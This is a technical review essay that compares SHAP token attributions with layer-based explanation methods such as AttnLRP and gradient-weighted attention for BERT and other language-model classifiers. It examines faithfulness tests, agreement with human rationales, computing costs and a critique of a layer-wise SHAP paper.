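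| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first calculation, the 4 gets half of the 24, and the 2 and 3 share the other half. With a baseline of zero, each number's Shapley value is 8 in both cases. Leave-one-out gives each number 24, because replacing any of them with zero makes the product zero.

You and colleagues then trained two small attention networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in a different order. Integrated gradients gave them identical scores, while AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. This regrouping was possible because the networks had no softmax. BERT applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents it. The result shows that AttnLRP's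 scores can depend on arbitrary details of a calculation, but it doesn't show how much this distorts an explanation of BERT.

Their second experiment did use BERT, fine-tuned on short reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDb. They compared AttnLRP with the older version of LRP, which sends relevance only through the values. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out. It also shows a removal gap, which is larger when removing low-scoring words changes the prediction little and removing high-scoring words changes it a lot.

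| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDb | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, ignoring the attention weights more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. You et al. also switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in one layer at a time, and agreement improved most in the middle and later layers. They suggest two reasons. The softmax produces positive weights even when there is no reason in the text to prefer any word, and AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a straight line, which can be far off when a word is removed completely.

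I doubt this settles the choice between the two versions. On IMDb the correlations are almost equal, and on SST AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap. AttnLRP was also better at finding the verb's subject in Arras and colleagues' test on BERT. Leave-one-out is a debatable standard because it misses redundant evidence, which might explain why no method agrees with it well on the longer IMDb reviews.

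### Scoring features instead of positions

If a position in a deep layer no longer stands for one word, another option is to score the concepts in its hidden state. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately, rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. SHAP can then treat the features as players instead of the tokens.

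Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this with the smallest GPT-2 and a sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 features for layer 7:

1. They ran SST-2 sentences through GPT-2 and recorded which features were active at the last token.
2. They trained two classifiers to predict sentiment from the features. A linear one reached 76.1% accuracy, and a small neural network that used only 116 features reached 73.5%.
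3. They computed SHAP scores for each classifier and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.
4. They strengthened each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved.

SHAP had some success identifying which features had large effects. The rank correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the effects was 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the neural network. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. The linear classifier's raw weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.410.

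The poor result on direction may come from combining scores across many sentences. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activity in the sentence and its average activity in the reference sentences. Both sets of sentences came from SST-2, so the positive and negative differences nearly cancel over 2,000 sentences. The sign of the remainder depends largely on which 100 sentences were used as the reference. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Among features active in the sentence, these scores correlated positively with the direction of the effects, but only at 0.144 and 0.094.

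SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with each other much better than with the interventions. For the neural network, the correlations between the three methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they may share the same error.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made two kinds of edit, each to 100 sentences. SHAP scores identified the changed features fairly well when the edit added a clause with a clear sentiment (0.792, where 0.5 is chance), but were close to chance when it deleted the only sentiment word (0.520). Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to stand out.

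All these comparisons are mismatched, because the SHAP scores explain classifiers that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained on GPT-2's features, while the interventions measure what GPT-2 itself does. A feature can help a separate classifier predict sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. In that case, the SHAP scores would describe the classifier correctly and still fail the test. A fairer test would use a model fine-tuned for sentiment, compute SHAP scores for its class score, and measure how the interventions change that same class score.

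## How does SHAP score against methods that use the layers?

SHAP usually scores about as well as the best layer-based methods on tests of which words a classifier relied on, but it does worse on tests of which words people would have picked. These two sets of words can be very different, as a small example shows.

### Five tests of a list of scores

Suppose a classifier gives "a slow but charming film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Explanation A ranks "charming" first and "but" second. Explanation B ranks "film" first and "charming" second. To test them, we hide some of the words and run the classifier again, with these invented results:

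| Visible words | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.90 |
| All except "charming" | 0.30 |
| All except "charming" and "but" | 0.20 |
| All except "film" | 0.85 |
| All except "film" and "charming" | 0.30 |
| Only "charming" | 0.95 |
| Only "film" | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's output falls when the top-ranked words are hidden. With one word hidden, it is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for A and 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 for B. A high value means the output depended on those words.

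Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only the top-ranked words stay visible. It is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 for A and 0.35 for B, and lower values are better. A's value is negative because the output is more positive for "charming" alone than for the full review, which also calls the film slow. Published scores are usually averages over several cutoffs, such as the top 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

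A deletion curve plots the model's output as words are hidden one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Over the first two steps, the output falls by an average of 0.65 for A and 0.325 for B. An insertion curve starts with every word hidden and plots the output as the words are revealed in the same order, so a good ranking restores the prediction quickly.

Human rationales are words that people marked as the reason for a label. The usual measure of their overlap with an explanation is F1, which combines precision (the share of the explanation's words that people also marked) with recall (the share of the marked words that the explanation includes). If people marked "charming film", A's top two words get an F1 of 0.5 and B's get 1.0. B scores higher even though its top-ranked word, "film", barely affects the classifier.

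In the fifth test, developers plant evidence in a known place. For example, they could add a meaningless word to every positive review in the training data, then check whether an explanation ranks that word first.

Comprehensiveness can show that the top words were necessary, but it misses evidence that a review repeats. To show that a few words were enough, sufficiency has to run the classifier on very damaged texts. Overlap with human rationales measures plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation looks to people. Planted evidence comes closest to a right answer, but only if the classifier uses it. Leemann and colleagues, for example, knew the weight of every word in their made-up reviews, but BERT had not learned those weights.

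Human rationales also vary between people, so an explanation can hardly match them better than they match each other. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) asked four people to mark the relevant words in a few texts from each of eight datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.39 for SST-2 and 0.33 for another set of film reviews.

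### Do deletion tests favour SHAP?

SHAP computes its scores by hiding words and recording the output. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the two curves also hide words and record the output, which gives SHAP an advantage on these tests. Leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of hiding each one, so no method can beat it on a comprehensiveness test that hides a single word. SHAP's advantage is less direct because it averages over many sets of hidden words.

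Side effects of masking can also raise SHAP's score. If the mask token itself pushes a classifier towards "negative", SHAP includes this push in its token scores, and a test that uses the same mask token counts it as a correct prediction. A method that traces relevance back through the layers never runs the classifier on a mask token, so its token scores can't include the push.

The tests still have some value, because the output does change when the words are hidden, and an explanation that predicts the change has captured something about the classifier. A fairer design would use different ways of hiding words for the explanation and the test. Another option is to train the classifier on masked texts as well as complete ones, since Hase and colleagues found that such training nearly removed the differences between ways of hiding words.

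A faithfulness score also depends on the model. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations after each removal. The scores often got worse, sometimes while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. The explanation methods were the same throughout, so the change came from how the models responded to damaged text. A SHAP score from one paper therefore can't be compared with an AttnLRP score from another, even if both are labeled comprehensiveness.

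### Comparing equal amounts of text

Some tests have a simpler bias because they let one explanation keep more of the text than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found this problem in two "soft" tests, which hide words at random instead of cutting the ranking off at a fixed point. In the soft version of sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying visible. A method with high average scores therefore keeps more words and preserves the prediction better, whether or not its ranking is good.

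The effect was large for film reviews explained with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing (hides one token's representation at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method | 62 | 0.138 |

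Random scores beat every established method in the table simply because they kept more than four times as many words.

The correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but the test keeps 2 words on average with the first set of scores and only 1.2 with the second. For $\pi=0.5$, the corrected test leaves the first set unchanged and takes the square root of the second ($\alpha=0.5$), which makes the two sets equal, so both methods get the same result. It repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

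After the correction, random scores had the lowest sufficiency for the same film reviews. But soft comprehensiveness still looks unreliable, because random scores ranked first of nine methods on SST-2 with another model, Mistral 7B. Part of the reason may be that the soft tests hide words by setting their embeddings to zero, which gives the model strange inputs. Hase and colleagues found that this hurt BERT's performance much more than using the mask token did.

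Grad-ELLM, which multiplies attention-based weights by gradients, had the best average comprehensiveness on Llama, 0.919 against 0.887 for the next-best method. That lead depends on one of the five datasets, a set of yes/no questions on which the scores are several times larger than on the other four. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of plain attention.

The nine methods did not include SHAP, and the models were general chat models given a prompt, not fine-tuned classifiers. Applying the test to SHAP would also require deciding how to handle negative scores, because a word's probability of staying visible can't be negative. The ordinary versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't need the correction as long as they hide the same number of words for every method. Most of the SHAP results below come from tests of that kind.

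### Finding the words the classifier uses

Leemann and colleagues compared SHAP with AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation that follows attention weights. They tested both on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers for film reviews (IMDb) and restaurant reviews (Yelp), and used 5,000 runs per text for SHAP. The table shows averages over the three models. Lower is better for insertion, where the score is the remaining gap to the full prediction, and higher is better for deletion.

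| Method | IMDb insertion | IMDb deletion | Yelp insertion | Yelp deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM, fitted to lightly edited texts | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.687 |
| AttnLRP | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

Leemann and colleagues call the first column a deletion test in their caption, but their text and appendix show that it is an insertion test.

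SHAP has the best or joint-best average in every column. Its lead over AttnLRP comes largely from GPT-2, where it scored better in all four comparisons. On BERT and DistilBERT, each method scored better in four of the eight comparisons, often by less than the uncertainty in the scores. SHAP and AttnLRP therefore seem to rank words about equally well for BERT-type classifiers. The networks were shallow, with two layers for IMDb and six for Yelp, so the results may not carry over to a full twelve-layer BERT.

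In the table, LIME, which hides words as SHAP does, scored clearly worse than AttnLRP, which doesn't. This eases the worry that deletion tests favour methods that hide words. Most of LIME's deficit comes from GPT-2, but the result still shows that hiding words, as the test does, isn't enough for a good score. AttnLRP's near-tie with SHAP is perhaps more impressive because AttnLRP doesn't hide words.

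Integrated gradients scored so badly that its settings are suspect. It scored 0.502 on IMDb insertion, close to the 0.537 of a single plain gradient, so averaging gradients along a path made little difference. You et al. also found almost no agreement between integrated gradients and leave-one-out on BERT, so the problem isn't limited to one experiment. A poor choice of reference input could explain both results.

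Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested SHAP against methods based on attention. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Run BERT once and save the attention weights of every layer and head.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each weight, and set negative gradients to zero.
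3. Multiply each weight by its gradient and average over all layers and heads.
4. Score each word by the resulting value for attention from CLS to that word.

These gradient-weighted attention scores are described as Shapley values of a game in which a set of words is worth the sum of its attention values. In such a game, no word affects what another contributes, so each word's Shapley value is just its own attention value, and calling it a Shapley value doesn't change the calculation.

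The test used BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2, IMDb and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. It hid words by replacing them with the mask token.

| Method | SST-2 comp. | SST-2 suff. | IMDb comp. | IMDb suff. | AG News comp. | AG News suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| CLS attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
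| CLS attention alone | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |

On SST-2, the differences between the top two methods were within the margin of error. On AG News, SHAP did better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On IMDb, it did better on sufficiency but clearly worse on comprehensiveness, at 0.178 against 0.236. When Eggen and colleagues kept only the top 20% of the words and checked whether the predicted label stayed the same, SHAP did better than the attention method on all three datasets.

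One possible reason for the IMDb result is that the test ranked words by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. If SHAP gives "charming" +0.5 and "slow" −0.4, the test hides "slow" right after "charming", which makes the review look more positive instead of less. The attention method avoids this problem because it has no negative scores. Long reviews often mix praise and criticism, which would make the problem worse on IMDb. This can't be the whole explanation, because keeping "slow" should also have worsened SHAP's result on sufficiency, and SHAP won that comparison.

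Eggen and colleagues could also compute exact Shapley values for sentences of at most 15 tokens. These scored 0.215 for comprehensiveness and 0.145 for sufficiency, while SHAP's estimates scored 0.216 and 0.138. The approximation did no visible harm on short texts, but this comparison doesn't show how much it affects the scores on long ones.

Plain attention weights do worse than SHAP in other work too. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on IMDb and on tweets labelled for hate speech. They removed the tokens each method ranked highest, and SHAP was more faithful for every model on both datasets. The tweets are a weak test because only 5.8% of them contain hate speech. A classifier that never detected any would be 94.2% accurate, while the best of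 the four models reached 91.3%.

Attention weights alone are also a weak comparison for SHAP, since they don't depend on the class being explained. If SHAP scores higher, that shows it is better than a poor layer-based explanation, but AttnLRP and gradient-weighted attention are a much harder test.

### Finding the words people mark

SHAP's weakest results come from *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026). The study fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and offensive language (HateXplain), then compared the top-scoring words with human rationales. It also introduced ExpNet, a small network that learns from marked examples which attention patterns go with important words. The study trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third.

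| Method | SST-2 F1 | CoLA F1 | HateXplain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

SHAP and LRP are practically tied on SST-2, but SHAP ranks last on HateXplain. People had marked only 38% of the words it picked there, compared with 54% for LRP. This is evidence that the two methods select different words in offensive posts, but it doesn't show which of them describes BERT better.

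The CoLA column means very little because the existing methods had to mark their top 15 tokens, and most CoLA sentences are so short that this covers nearly every word. Several methods had perfect recall and a precision of about 0.216, which gives an F1 of about 0.355, the same as marking the entire sentence. Only ExpNet scored noticeably higher.

The random score for CoLA can't be right either. Random marking has the same precision on average as marking everything, and lower recall, so its F1 should not exceed the 0.355 for marking everything, but the reported value is 0.387. The precision and recall in the appendix would make sense if the random scores for CoLA and HateXplain had been swapped. In that case, SHAP would be above chance on CoLA and even further below it on HateXplain, where LRP and integrated gradients would also fall below chance.

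ExpNet leads on SST-2 for the same reason that the soft tests are biased. The other methods could mark only three tokens per review, while ExpNet marked every token that scored above a threshold, which came to more than twice as many words as people marked. It found 66% of the human-marked words, but only 28.5% of the words it marked matched theirs, compared with 39.2% for SHAP. The comparison would have been fairer if every method had marked the same number of tokens.

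A result for ExpNet shows even more clearly that an explanation can agree with people without being faithful to the model. ExpNet uses 24 attention weights per word from BERT's last layer: 12 for attention from CLS to the word and 12 for attention from the word to CLS. The second set can't affect the prediction, because it changes only the word's own final hidden state and the output layer uses only the state at CLS. Yet on HateXplain, a version of ExpNet restricted to these 12 weights agreed with people better than the full version did, with an F1 of 0.503 compared with 0.473.

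The two annotators who marked SST-2 in Mihaila's study had an agreement of 0.84, far above the 0.39 that Tropeano and colleagues measured. According to the appendix, they checked words that a language model had already highlighted. If so, they started from the same suggestions, which would raise their agreement without making the rationales more reliable.

Leemann and colleagues' results on restaurant reviews show that the choice of test can change which method scores best. People had marked the important words in these reviews, and each method's score was the probability that it ranked a marked word above an unmarked one.

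| Model | SHAP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.800 | 0.813 |
| DistilBERT | 0.668 | 0.703 |
| GPT-2 | 0.671 | 0.699 |

On all three models, AttnLRP matched people slightly better than SHAP did, but SHAP scored better in the deletion test on Yelp reviews. This could be because deletion tests are biased towards SHAP, or because the classifiers use different words from the ones people notice.

AttnLRP also agreed better than SHAP with the word weights of a naive Bayes model, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for SHAP. The naive Bayes model gives each word a fixed weight based on how often it occurs in positive and negative film reviews. Leemann and colleagues treat these weights as a stand-in for the truth, but naive Bayes ignores context, so an explanation that correctly showed "not" reversing "good" would score lower.

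CA-LIG, which combines integrated gradients and attention gradients from every layer, has been compared with human rationales only on text. Mersha and Kalita used the Movie Reviews dataset and selected the top 5% to 50% of tokens, with at least five per review. CA-LIG had a higher F1 than every baseline across this range. The paper plots the scores as curves but doesn't list the values, so the gain can't be stated precisely.

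Those baselines were integrated gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, LRP, attention rollout and last-layer attention. They did not include SHAP or any other method that hides words. The result is evidence that CA-LIG picks more plausible words than several gradient, relevance and attention methods, but not that it improves on SHAP.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using all the layers, because a simpler version of CA-LIG that uses only the last layer also beat every baseline. Mersha and Kalita ran deletion and insertion tests only on images. CA-LIG scored 0.617 for insertion, against 0.567 for the next-best method, and 0.215 for deletion, against 0.237 (lower is better for deletion). They therefore did not directly test their claim that CA-LIG is more faithful on text.

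Judgements by eye have the same limitation as human rationales. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* ranked integrated gradients as more faithful than SHAP and attention rollout for a DistilBERT model on SST-2. It defined faithfulness as whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, and reported no scores. In Leemann and colleagues' deletion tests on DistilBERT, integrated gradients did far worse than SHAP. The first study's more useful observation is that SHAP's scores changed noticeably with small changes in its reference data.

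### Computing costs

A method's running time depends as much on its settings as on whether it uses the layers. The table shows seconds per text from three experiments on different hardware, so only times in the same column can be compared.

| Method | DistilBERT, 5,000 runs for SHAP and LIME | BERT-base | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 11.56 | 0.94 | not tested |
| LIME | 3.93 | 8.33 | not tested |
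| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 5.08 | 6.45 |
| LRP or AttnLRP | 0.02 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Last-layer attention | not tested | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Value zeroing | not tested | not tested | 45.20 |

The first column comes from Leemann and colleagues, the second from Mihaila and the third from the study of retained information. SHAP took over 500 times as long as integrated gradients in the first experiment and less than a fifth as long in the second. The most likely reason for the difference is the number of runs. In Leemann and colleagues' tests, SHAP's time rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of runs, from 2.35 seconds for 1,000 runs to 23.08 seconds for 10,000.

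Relevance propagation needs less computation than SHAP in both experiments that include the two methods. Eggen and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention needs about as little as relevance propagation, since both take only one forward and one backward pass. On a BERT-type classifier where both AttnLRP and SHAP can be run, AttnLRP ranks words similarly to SHAP in a small fraction of the computing time. This seems a better argument for AttnLRP than any claim about context.

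CA-LIG doesn't have this advantage. It needs roughly 600 gradient passes per text, and Mersha and Kalita recommend it mainly for offline analysis. SHAP's partition explainer is probably faster on short texts, but its number of runs grows with text length, while CA-LIG's number of passes stays the same.

### Results that SHAP scores cannot compete for

All the comparisons above test a ranking of input tokens, including those for CA-LIG, because the overlap with human rationales uses only its final list of words. A good F1 therefore doesn't support CA-LIG's curve across the layers. To test that curve, researchers would have to intervene on the layers.

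Such a test couldn't evaluate SHAP scores computed at the output, because those scores don't describe layers or links between positions. A paper that reports a layer curve or a map of links can claim to offer information that SHAP doesn't, but it can't claim to outperform SHAP on that test.

Tests of depth and flow are at an early stage, and Eggen and colleagues know of no widely accepted measure of how well an explanation reflects a model's internal workings. One could scramble the attention weights and check whether the explanation predicts the damage. Eggen and colleagues object that the weights were trained together with the rest of the network, so changing them alone creates a model that no training would have produced. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to masked texts, which change the input rather than the inside of the network.

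One experiment in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* separates part of the information flow from the words by repeating the tests with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. Hiding "not" then removes the information stored at that position but can't change the attention weights. In the normal version, hiding the word can change both.

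Freezing the attention weights changed the order of the methods. On Llama, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine for comprehensiveness, and value zeroing rose from second-to-last to first. The two versions of the test measure different things, so neither ranking is the correct one. SHAP's ordinary scores correspond to the normal version, because the network recomputes its attention on every run. Measuring what "not" contributes while attention stays fixed requires access to the layers.

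Interactions between words provide a limited link between a model's outputs and the flow of information through its layers. Eggen and colleagues computed exact Shapley interactions for a few sentences and compared them with BERT's attention between the same pairs of words. The correlation with the attention weights was weak and inconsistent. The correlation with the gradients of the output with respect to those weights was stronger and appeared in more layers and heads. One would expect this if many attention links carry information that has little effect on the class score. For example, an interaction of −3 between "not" and "good" shows that the classifier combines the two words somewhere, and a strong link between their positions in layer 4 is one place where it could have done so.

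## Did layer-wise SHAP improve on SHAP at the output?

Thogesan and colleagues call SHAP scores at the output "static" and report that applying SHAP to separate layers of BERT gives much better explanations. Their experiment can't show this, because they changed both the layer and the size of the units they scored, and then judged the results by eye.

They start from a BERT model fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and proceed in four steps:

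1. A language-processing library, spaCy, picks out noun, verb, adjective and prepositional phrases.
2. SHAP hides whole phrases by replacing them with padding tokens.
3. This produces one set of scores for the embedding layer and another for the encoder, the stack of transformer layers above it.
4. For each phrase, they add up the scores of its words and then add the results across layers.

They also plot the attention each phrase receives. Their baseline is SHAP applied to BERT's output, which gives one score per token. They write that all other factors are the same.

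### Three sentences

Thogesan and colleagues say they ran the method on all the sentences in two datasets, but they discuss only three. For the film review about Parker and Donovan, they describe these scores:

| Part of the review | Embedding layer | Encoder | Tokens, at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "neither parker" | positive | positive | positive |
| "a typical romantic lead" | negative | slightly negative | "romantic" and "lead" strongly positive |
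| "but" | none given | none given | negative |
| "they" | positive | positive | negative |
| "a fresh, quirky charm" | negative | positive | none given for the phrase |
| "the formula" | negative | strongly negative | strongly negative |

They say that the encoder scores show how "but" connects the earlier praise, "a fresh, quirky charm", to later criticism, "to the formula". In the review, both phrases come after "but", and the clause before it says that neither actor is a typical romantic lead. The discussion gives no layer score for "but", which is a conjunction and so fits none of the four phrase types. Its only score for the word comes from the method that they say misses transitions.

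The choice of phrases also splits the negation. "Neither parker", "donovan" and "a typical romantic lead" are separate units, so no short phrase contains both "neither" and the description it negates. Thogesan and colleagues attribute the negative score for "a typical romantic lead" to the critical tone of "typical", but the review says that neither actor is a typical romantic lead.

The second sentence is "Read the book, forget the movie!" At the embedding layer, the whole sentence contributes most to the negative class, and "forget the movie" strengthens the criticism. In the encoder, "forget the movie" has a strongly positive score and "the book" a negative one, which Thogesan and colleagues describe as a "nuanced sentiment balance". The paper doesn't say which class the encoder scores explain. The signs would make more sense if it were the negative class, because a positive score would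 then be evidence of criticism.

The third is a sarcastic complaint about another email and an overdue order. BERT wrongly labelled it positive. "Oh great, another email" and "I just love waiting" have positive scores, while "waiting an extra week" and "I ordered two months ago" have negative ones. This suggests that BERT took "great" and "love" literally, which is useful for a developer to know.

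The paper concludes that the method identified sarcasm, but the phrases' opposite signs don't show this, because a sincere review with mixed feelings would have them too. Thogesan and colleagues add that token scores fail to explain such errors, but they show token scores only for the first sentence. High scores for "great" and "love" could have pointed to the same mistake.

### Which number do the layer scores explain?

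SHAP always explains a number, and the paper doesn't specify which number it uses for each layer. There are at least three possibilities.

| What the software hides | What it records | Embedding scores | Encoder scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases in the text | The class score | Ordinary SHAP scores for phrases | The same scores again |
| Phrases in the text | A number computed from the layer's vectors | Changes in that number before BERT has combined any words | Changes in that number, which may have little to do with sentiment |
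| Vectors in the layer | The class score | Ordinary SHAP scores for phrases | The importance of the hidden states at those positions |

The written description, in which SHAP passes masked texts to BERT and measures how much the model's output changes, fits the top row best. But with that method the two layers would have identical scores, apart from sampling noise, and "a fresh, quirky charm" is negative in one layer and positive in the other.

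If the software instead computes a number from each layer's vectors, the result depends heavily on how it does so. Applying the classifier's output layer to the vector at CLS, the obvious choice, would give every phrase a score of exactly zero at the embedding layer, because that vector is the same there for every review. Averaging all the vectors would give nonzero scores, but nothing makes such an average a measure of sentiment. Eggen and colleagues note, in discussing their own attention-based method, that Shapley values computed from a substitute for the model's output describe the model only as well as the substitute does.

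The most sensible design would be to hide vectors and record the class score. At the embedding layer, however, replacing the token vector of "charm" with that of a padding token is the same as replacing the word in the text. With the same units and mask, the scores at the embedding layer are therefore identical to the SHAP scores at the output.

None of the three possibilities supports the paper's claim that "romantic" loses some of its positive effect at the embedding layer because of critical words nearby. A word's embedding contains nothing about its neighbours, and *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) confirms that this layer merges the word's different meanings into a single vector. If embedding scores explain the class score, they can reflect context, but only because the twelve layers above combine the words.

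Adding the embedding and encoder scores doesn't help. If both explain the class score, the sum counts the same prediction twice. If they explain different quantities, the sum has no clear unit, and the layer with the larger scores determines whether "a fresh, quirky charm" is scored as praise or criticism.

### What else changed besides the layer

The new method scores phrases in layers, while the baseline scores tokens at the output. Any difference between their results could come from the phrases, the layers or both.

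The clearest improvement that Thogesan and colleagues report is putting split words back together, which has nothing to do with layers. They criticise the baseline for splitting "quirky" into "qui" and "rky", and credit the layered method with rejoining them. They cite TransSHAP, by Kokalj and colleagues, as the source of their baseline, but TransSHAP scores whole words, so it doesn't split "quirky". Kokalj and colleagues had also suggested, as a next step, extending TransSHAP to larger units of grammatically linked words, and TransSHAP uses only inputs and outputs.

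The phrases also overlap. "Formula" is part of "the formula", "to the formula" and the clause "they bring a fresh, quirky charm to the formula". If the word scores −0.4, it adds −1.2 to the total for all phrases, so the phrase scores no longer sum to the change in the class score. Shapley values also require players that can be present or absent independently, but hiding "to the formula" also hides "the formula".

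The paper is also unclear about how it scores a phrase. Its formula adds up the word scores, but its description suggests that the score is the effect of hiding the whole phrase. In the invented example "charming, but empty", the word scores of −0.5 for "but" and −2.5 for "empty" add up to −3.0. If "but empty" is treated as a single unit, its SHAP score is −2.75, because two units, rather than three, then share the joint effect of −1.5.

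If the baseline also uses padding tokens, that choice is a problem for both methods. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) compared a model's outputs for texts made only of padding tokens and texts made only of mask tokens. Ideally, these outputs would be near zero.

| Number of tokens | Only padding tokens | Only mask tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
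| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

The review about Parker and Donovan takes up 25 positions. If this model gave it a class score of 3, the SHAP scores would sum to 2.95 with mask tokens but only 2.20 with padding tokens. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training changes the padding token's vector, whereas BERT learns to treat the mask token as a missing word. Their evidence is one small table, but it is a good reason not to assume padding is neutral.

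Thogesan and colleagues did not measure faithfulness or agreement with people, so no measurement supports their claim to outperform SHAP. They left out human evaluation because they lacked time and it is complex to organise, and they left out other explanation methods to keep the study focused. These limits are understandable in a short paper.

### What larger units achieve by themselves

Scoring phrases is a good idea, because a score for "a fresh, quirky charm" is easier to read than scores for "qui" and "rky". Other researchers have tested larger units without using the layers.

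In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared SHAP scores for tokens and for sentences on four BERT-type models and three datasets. They computed each explanation ten times and checked how far the top-scoring quarter of tokens or sentences agreed between runs. Agreement was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences. Part of this gain is almost automatic, since the top quarter of a short review may be only one or two sentences. The gain also required hiding whole sentences. When they added up token scores to get sentence scores instead, the sentence scores often varied more than the token scores did.

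They also asked people to label texts with the most important tokens or sentences highlighted.

| Highlighting | Correct, film reviews | Correct, Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted tokens on both tasks, though neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For film reviews, they did best with no highlighting. Readable units may therefore help less than one would expect.

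*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) includes a smaller experiment, in which its two authors marked positive and negative words and phrases in 30 examples. The rank correlation between one author's marks and the explanation was 0.31 when the method removed single words and 0.66 when it removed grammatical units. They put little weight on the result because phrases were hard to label, but the improvement required no change in access to the model.

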